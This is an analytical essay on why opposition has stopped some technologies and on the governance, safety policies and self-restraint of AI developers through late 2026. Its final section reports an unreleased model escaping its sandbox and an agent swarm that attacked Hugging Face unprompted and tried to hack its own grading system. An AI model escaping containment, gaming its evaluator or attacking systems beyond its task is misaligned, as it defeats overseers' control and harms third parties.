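The American government had a strong reason to act too. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from carrying out the Montreal Protocol alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. On that estimate, the protocol was worth carrying out even if other countries did not comply.

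DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning them, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted some substitutes, which also harmed the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Greenpeace complained in *Du Pont* that the treaty still protected the industry's profits, because developing countries could keep using CFCs until 2010 and the main substitutes until 2040.

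CFCs show that a determined industry can change course, though slowly. American production ended at the close of 1995, about 22 years after the first public warning. That is twice as long as PFOA lasted once its dangers were widely known, and slightly less time than asbestos lasted.

### Nuclear power

Some countries stopped building nuclear power stations while others continued. In the United States, cost was a large part of the reason. Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected in the 1970s, and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for nearly thirty years. The industry was already in trouble before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

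Opposition raised the cost further. Regulators often changed their requirements after construction had begun, and builders had to alter half-finished plants. Since the 1980s companies have abandoned 90 reactors during construction, 40 of them in the United States (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*). Two utilities in South Carolina gave up on a pair of reactors in 2017. The estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only with federal support. Recent Chinese reactors have cost about $2 billion each and taken four to six years to build.

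AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in American reactor construction costs. It also describes a vicious circle in which companies that build fewer reactors learn less about building them cheaply, and so build even fewer.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactor closed in 1990. Italy still imports nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

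Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest case of opposition stopping a profitable technology. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government allowed reactors to run longer, which Harrison reports was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Huge crowds protested in Germany, and Merkel's party faced state elections in which the Greens were gaining ground. Within months her government had closed about half the country's nuclear capacity and set a date for closing the rest. Energy companies sued, but the last three reactors shut in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

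France also had large anti-nuclear protests, but it continued with nuclear power. It had little oil, gas or cheap coal of its own, and a state-owned utility had built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

Makarin and colleagues found that the worldwide slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl came mainly from democracies, and they think fossil fuel interests helped cause it. In the United States, coal, oil and gas companies gave more to politicians after the accident. Individual members of Congress then tended to vote against nuclear power more after receiving more of this money, which had not been true before the accident. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also printed more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear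 power much more often, but showed no greater interest in other public safety issues.

The study is a preliminary draft, and donors may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. It also can't explain why American reactor orders stopped before Chernobyl. But it suggests that public fear has more effect when a rival industry can profit from it. Coal and gas companies sold the replacement for nuclear power, whereas DuPont hoped to replace CFCs with its own products.

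### Genetically modified crops

Seed companies make genetically modified (GM) crops by changing a plant's genes, often so that it survives a weedkiller or resists insects. World sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, according to *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the protests against GM crops.

European opinion turned against GM crops just as they arrived. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. No GM food had caused a disaster. Harrison points to the mad cow disease scandal of 1996 and the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, though neither had a logical connection to GM food. Campaigners had objected to GM crops since the 1980s, and now people suddenly began to listen to them.

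The major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. This cost them little, because they could buy conventional maize and soya, and the GM versions offered shoppers almost nothing new. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more GM crops, and the European Union approved none until 2004. In 2018 European farmers planted only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

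The same companies sold the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, but European campaigners could win one country at a time, and a few national governments were enough to block the whole EU. Green parties sat in the French and German governments. American campaigners faced federal regulators who had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, and an industry that spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. American farmers also adopted the crops quickly. By 1999 about half of the country's soya was GM, so a ban would have hurt many farmers as well as a few seed companies.

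Opposition closed the European market to GM crops only in part, and the technology stayed profitable elsewhere. European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya, and Monsanto, the leading seed company, kept expanding in the Americas.

### Facial recognition

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Civil rights groups feared that similar errors in software that identifies faces would lead police to arrest innocent people.

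After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, three companies restricted their facial recognition technology within one week in June. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Congress never passed the law that Microsoft wanted. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded, and in 2023 the company signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government for a biometric system that includes face matching. IBM said the system was not for mass surveillance.

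Police continued to use facial recognition from other suppliers. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, said in 2023 that American police had used its system for nearly a million searches. Established companies such as NEC and Idemia also kept selling the technology. Several cities banned police from using it, but New Orleans and the state of Virginia loosened their bans within two years.

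The pauses cost the three companies little, since police sales were a tiny part of their business, and may have left the market to less careful sellers. An Illinois law achieved more by letting people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. In 2022 Clearview settled another case under the same law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

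### Which features mattered?

The table compares these cases on five features that might explain why opposition succeeds. The figure for CFCs comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

| Case | Profit at stake | Substitute | Producers | Visibility | Government support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low margins in a market of $2.7 billion a year | Yes, but dearer | About five large ones | High | Lost by 1987 | Stopped |
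| Nuclear power, Germany | About €73 billion | Coal, imports, renewables | Four utilities | Very high | Lost in 2011 | Stopped |
| Nuclear power, France | Large | Mostly imported fuel | One state-owned utility | Very high | Strong | Continued |
| GM crops, Europe | Part of a $2.3 billion world market | Conventional seed | A few | High once labelled | Divided | Nearly stopped |
| GM crops, United States | Most of that market | Conventional seed | The same few | Low, with no labels | Strong | Continued |
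| Facial recognition for police | Small for the three that paused | Ordinary detective work | Many | Low | Mixed | Continued |

The two groups do not differ consistently in how much profit was at stake. German utilities lost a great deal of money, while police forces kept using a product that earned Amazon very little.

Opposition seems more likely to succeed when the technology has a good substitute. Wherever it succeeded, people could keep their refrigerators, electric light or cheap bread, just as drivers could keep buying petrol after lead was removed from it. But a substitute is not enough, because American farmers could also have gone back to conventional seed and yet kept planting genetically modified crops.

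An activity is easier to stop when few companies do it, because a government or a campaign has fewer of them to deal with. The facial recognition pauses failed partly because many other companies sold the same thing. An activity is also easier to stop when it is visible. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, while some police chiefs learned only from journalists that their officers had been trying out Clearview.

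Government support fits the results best, but this is partly circular, since a government that bans a technology has by definition stopped supporting it. Government support also changes quickly. A forecaster looking at Germany in 2010 would have seen a government that had just extended the life of its reactors. The outcome there depended on how easily opponents could change the government's mind. The Greens threatened Merkel's party at the polls, and a few countries could block the EU on GM crops.

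Protest was only part of the reason governments restricted these technologies. Harrison guesses that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt on new GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30, and of the early CFC bans by 5 to 25. These figures are rough, since he spent only a few hours on most of the cases, and they may be biased, since he has joined AI protests himself.

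The table has far too few cases to settle the matter. It has six rows drawn from four technologies, but five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. It also includes only cases in which somebody stopped or paused, so it can't show how often opposition fails.

### Is holding back unusual?

AI Impacts has looked for more cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three it has investigated:

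- **Geoengineering**, such as cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments. In 2021 Harvard researchers put off a test flight in Sweden, which would have released no particles at all, after the Indigenous Saami Council and others objected.
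- **Nuclear power** would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, to the countries that held back.
- **Challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives from Covid-19 and $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Ethics committees seldom allow them. A committee gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but little credit if a vaccine arrives sooner.

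In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues from a longer list of cases that restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have avoided human cloning and gene editing without a treaty. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than most people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

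These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they are weaker evidence about companies, because in some of them nobody stood to make the trillion dollars at stake. AI Impacts admits that its biggest doubt is who would have collected the money. A cooler planet would benefit almost everyone, but no company could charge them for it. Releasing a vaccine two months earlier might have saved many lives without earning Pfizer much more.

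One commenter on Harrison's article objects that none of his examples involved companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replies that €73 billion was at stake in Germany, and that industries usually spend far less on lobbying than they could. This is a fair answer about how much money was at stake, but German utilities could only lose profits they already expected, while a company with a new technology may hope for profits with no obvious limit.

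Many of these technologies were also easy to monitor. AI Impacts notes that anyone can tell early on that a company is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine. The danger from reactors grows roughly in line with their number, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk. Opposition that only partly succeeds is worth much less if a single system could cause a global disaster.

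Rivalry between countries is a third difference, though it has not always prevented restraint. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for two decades and abandoned the effort in 1968, after public opinion had turned and the costs had grown. Kazakhstan inherited a large nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union and had given it up by 1995. But Sweden had also decided that a small arsenal might draw it into a war, and Kazakhstan received American money and help. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Harrison accepts that governments consider AI strategically more important than most of his examples.

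### What stopping nuclear power cost

Stopping a technology can do more harm than the technology would have done. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, modelled how German power stations would have run after 2011 if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. This cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution killed more people. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. They conclude that policymakers would have thought the closures worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

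In a 2015 survey cited in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), 81% of Germans supported them anyway. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, asked what would have happened if both countries had cut coal instead of nuclear power after Fukushima. They multiplied the lost nuclear output by the difference in deaths per terawatt-hour between coal and nuclear power. Coal causes about 14 deaths per terawatt-hour in Germany and 12 in Japan, while nuclear power causes very few, even counting accidents. They estimated that the two countries could have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017, equal to about two years of Japan's total emissions. The true death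 rate from coal could be anywhere from half as high to 30% higher.

The figure of 28,000 counts the people a better choice would have saved, so it is not an estimate of how many the closures killed. Japan replaced much of its nuclear power with gas, which is far cleaner than coal. By 2017 it had generated an extra 155 terawatt-hours from coal and 633 from gas. At Kharecha and Sato's death rates, that extra fuel killed about 2,300 people.

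Makarin and colleagues estimate a much larger loss from the slowdown after Chernobyl, 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States, though they warn against taking the total literally. It looks too high. The American figure comes to nearly 4 million years of life lost annually, or almost 400,000 deaths a year if each person who died lost ten years. Kharecha and Sato cite studies that estimate between 17,000 and 52,000 deaths a year from all American electricity generation in 2005 and 2010. Power stations were dirtier in the 1980s, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

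None of these estimates fully includes the benefits of having fewer reactors, such as a lower chance of another Fukushima. But the slowdown also made some reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they had not built new ones, and that such reactors have more accidents.

Much of the harm came from the order in which countries closed their power stations. Germany was already building wind and solar farms quickly in 2011. If it had used them to replace coal before closing its reactors, it could still have ended nuclear power, with far fewer deaths.

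## Can an AI company be set up to restrain itself?

Most of the pressure that stopped CFCs and German reactors came from outside the companies. Several AI developers have tried to build restraint into their own companies. OpenAI put a non-profit in charge of its business, Anthropic let a trust choose most of its board, and the leading developers have published conditions under which they would hold back a model. Such arrangements are easy to keep while safety and profit don't conflict, but some of these companies have now had to choose between the two.

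### When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders wanted the non-profit to outrank investors. They capped profits and advised investors to think of their money as a donation. But in 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board used its strongest power by dismissing Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

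The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and no court overturned its decision. It lost because the staff could move to Microsoft within days and leave it in charge of an empty company. But this was a poor test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The directors also gave almost no reasons in public. More of the staff might have supported them if they had published evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

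In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring that October. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, but the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business.

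OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general about its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest, since it received 26% of the business. At November's valuation, a stake of that size would be worth about $325 billion.

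Normally, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee would therefore have to overrule him after he had judged a model safe. It now has a clear legal right to do so, but the board was not defeated in 2023 for lack of legal rights. OpenAI's staff also have more money at stake than they did then. But delaying one model is much milder than dismissing a popular chief executive, and the attorney general could go to court if OpenAI ignored the committee. The arrangement should work best for short delays that the committee can explain to the staff.

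### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped select the first ones. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the four trustees in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, a global health expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

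The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it does not fully control the fourth seat. If it wants to fill that seat, or to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. So the trust can be sure of only three seats, and the founders choose three others. As Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The employees also have large shareholdings to protect.

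One of the trust's board seats was also empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive broke any tie under the rules in force before the flotation, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust could end the even split by filling the seat, but the directors it picks do not necessarily vote together.

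Going public reduced outside investors' influence over the board. Before the IPO, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders now use a special share to choose who fills that seat and two others. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company wanted to protect its leaders from shareholder pressure. Public shareholders have influence mainly when most of the founders cannot agree. The founders' votes then generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

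The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, but they do have some direct power over risk. Anthropic must regularly publish a report on the dangers of its models, which its chief executive and a senior safety officer normally approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a useful check because the argument is convenient for the company. However, the board can change the rule without the trust's consent, though it must consult the trust about the change.

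Nobody outside Anthropic can say how easily others could dissolve the trust, because the agreement governing it is not public. There is also no public record of the trust blocking anything the founders wanted. That could mean the trust is weak, or that the founders have avoided proposals it would reject.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit from investor lawsuits, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the people the company might harm, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

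### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. No other leading developer has made such a direct promise to stop competing.

A promise like this could change the two-company race, because the company in second place would gain nothing by cutting corners to catch up. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has a strong financial reason to answer no. Two of its researchers could honestly disagree on both points. OpenAI and Anthropic are now close competitors, so it would be hard to say which of them should help the other. The promise might have worked better if OpenAI had let an outside panel decide when it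 applied.

### How Anthropic's pause promise changed

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the tests and safeguards it requires before it builds or releases a more capable model. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits.

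Anthropic's policy has changed eight times since. The table compares its main promises.

| | 2023 | October 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Do not train or deploy the model | "Strongly consider" a pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency | Might lower safeguards, but would admit it and lobby for regulation | Promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful |
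| Safeguards for future models | Define each level before reaching it | Dropped this promise in March 2025 | Recommends safeguards to the whole industry |
| Longest gap between full tests or reports | Three months | Six months | Six months |

Some of the changes were sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Others are harder to judge. In May 2025, just before a security standard first took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that the company no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger. That may be right, but the company will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

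The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The US government had done little about AI safety. And no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need later, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

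People disagreed about how much had changed. In a forum post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its promises if rivals did not make similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic who replied on the website LessWrong called the change massive and said that Anthropic's staff had never told him their promise depended on other companies. The older exceptions support the employee's account, but Anthropic could have stated them much more prominently.

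In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the model is safe, or until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all close competitors are careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If several companies are level and at least one of them is reckless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

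Anthropic expects that situation to arise, and it has a serious reason for not promising to pause. If it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. But a company is also most tempted to cut corners in this situation, so the promise lapses when it would be most useful. The second promise is easy to escape too, because if even one competitor is secretive, Anthropic won't have strong evidence about all its competitors.

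OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless release could lead all three to do so.

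The frameworks have still achieved something. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and some other companies built similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic has also met at least one of the voluntary goals it introduced in 2026, which was to build an automated system that finds at least as many weaknesses in its biological weapons filters as its outside bounty hunters do. It judged in October that the system had met this goal, nearly three months early. Companies could do all of this while selling their models. The frameworks have achieved much less where restraint would require a long delay.

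### An outside check on Anthropic's case

A company that writes its own safety rules usually also decides whether it has met them. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of one such decision. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR checked that part of the report with access to some unpublished material.

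METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, which had a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because it had seen no sign, in its own tests or in the months since the model's release, that the model could automate research.

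So Anthropic had reached the right answer for reasons that did not support it. That was harmless this time, but a company could reach a wrong answer in the same way. The review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. But it could not have stopped a release, and people were already using the model. Anthropic's policy also did not automatically require the review. It requires one when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside expert would need. Since April 2026, it also requires one when the trust asks for it.

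METR's point about research speeding up soon became important. Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's researchers, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026. In early November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the second condition. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR and relied on a newer METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before. METR had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers cannot check this finding themselves.

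On the day Anthropic went public, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had put part of its safety policy into effect. Crossing the threshold brings more outside review and triggers the conditional promises about rivals. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to either show that its safeguards were adequate or pause.

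### What employees can do

A developer's employees know more about its models than almost anyone outside, and the company cannot build new models without them. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive. Employees could also use it to stop a dangerous release, but most of them would have to agree.

Smaller groups have had less success. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on how to control superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Former employees later told Fortune that the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team after Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

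That month Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, although he believed his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the demand and let former employees keep their shares. Public embarrassment led the company to change its policy quickly, but it gave up little by doing so.

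In June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about AI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, let staff report concerns anonymously, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not illegal.

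Anthropic now accepts much of this in its policy. It promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and it lets them report breaches anonymously. But in July 2026 it stopped sharing its full risk reports with all staff who had normal security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 people, or about 4% of its workforce, and gives the others a version with a few sensitive details removed. This makes leaks of dangerous information less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

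California law has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, but mainly those whose job is to manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have less protection.

Employees have also tried to influence how their companies' models are used. In February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the US military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within days, although Altman said it included similar limits. The signatories may have helped obtain those limits, but Altman had other reasons to want them. The signatories, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, were not threatening to leave together.

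### Must a leading company maximise profit?

One common argument is that no internal arrangement can restrain a leading developer for long. Only large technology companies and investors can pay for the computing power needed to build the best models, and they will not keep paying for models that a company might refuse to sell. If a company tries to put safety first, its backers can move their money and computing power to a rival, and its researchers will follow. Only companies that pursue profit therefore stay in front, and they keep their trusts and promises only until these become expensive.

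Much of what has happened fits this argument. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff when OpenAI's board intervened, investors got rid of the profit cap, and Anthropic withdrew its pause promise before keeping it became costly. Anthropic's suppliers also have several kinds of influence over it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money to pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November.

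Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI while their profits were capped, and into Anthropic knowing that a trust would choose most of its board. There are few leading developers, so an investor who dislikes their terms has few alternatives. Companies also have some room to earn less. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. With the same costs, it could have lost about $1.8 billion of revenue that quarter before its adjusted operating profit fell to zero.

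Anthropic has given up revenue several times. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, which was probably several per cent of its revenue, then running at about $5 billion a year. Anthropic cited national security, but the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models.

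OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers had only days to examine new models, according to the Financial Times. Competition had grown in the meantime, though OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

The claim that only profit-maximisers stay in front is therefore too strong. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot and is still one of the leading developers four years later. However, these companies have mostly given up sales or a few months' time, and none has knowingly given up its place among the leaders. Anthropic's share prospectus suggests that it doesn't intend to. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company plays down what it would sacrifice for safety and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems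 with little or no human work.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models eleven days after going public, so that safety and security could catch up. No shareholder could have forced it to pause, and its founders had enough votes to ignore any who objected. A company can keep developing models without selling them, so the pause may reduce Anthropic's revenue without weakening its competitive position. If OpenAI or Google releases something clearly better in the meantime, Anthropic will have to choose between continuing the pause and keeping its position.

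## What happened after AI company leaders called for a slower pace?

Anthropic paused its releases at the end of November 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His call made that autumn an unusual test of corporate momentum, because the people in charge had said publicly that their own work was moving too fast. By early December, Anthropic had begun to let outside evaluators in, and both it and OpenAI had held back some work. But the industry still had no common limit on its pace, and both companies had released stronger models that autumn.

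### A week in September

OpenAI had slowed down once before the call. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a sealed computer system meant to isolate it.

Three weeks later, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the issue to a much larger audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares to leave and told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Giving up shares ten weeks before a record flotation is good evidence that he meant it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's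 research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

OpenAI made its own appeal for a slower race on 9 September (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Altman then told staff that the company might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also short of computing power that week and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A pause would therefore have hurt the company less than usual.

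Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman and Musk soon backed it, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for calling for a slowdown when he did. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. An incident had also alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anything, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

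He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is a lot to study. He believed spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

By pacing, he meant limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He did not mean an end to training or technical progress. His plan had three steps:

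1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside examiners access to its premises and systems similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
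3. **Coordination with countries such as China.** The easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Anthropic promised only the first step. The other two were proposals that needed other people's consent, so a lack of progress on them would not necessarily mean Anthropic had broken its word.

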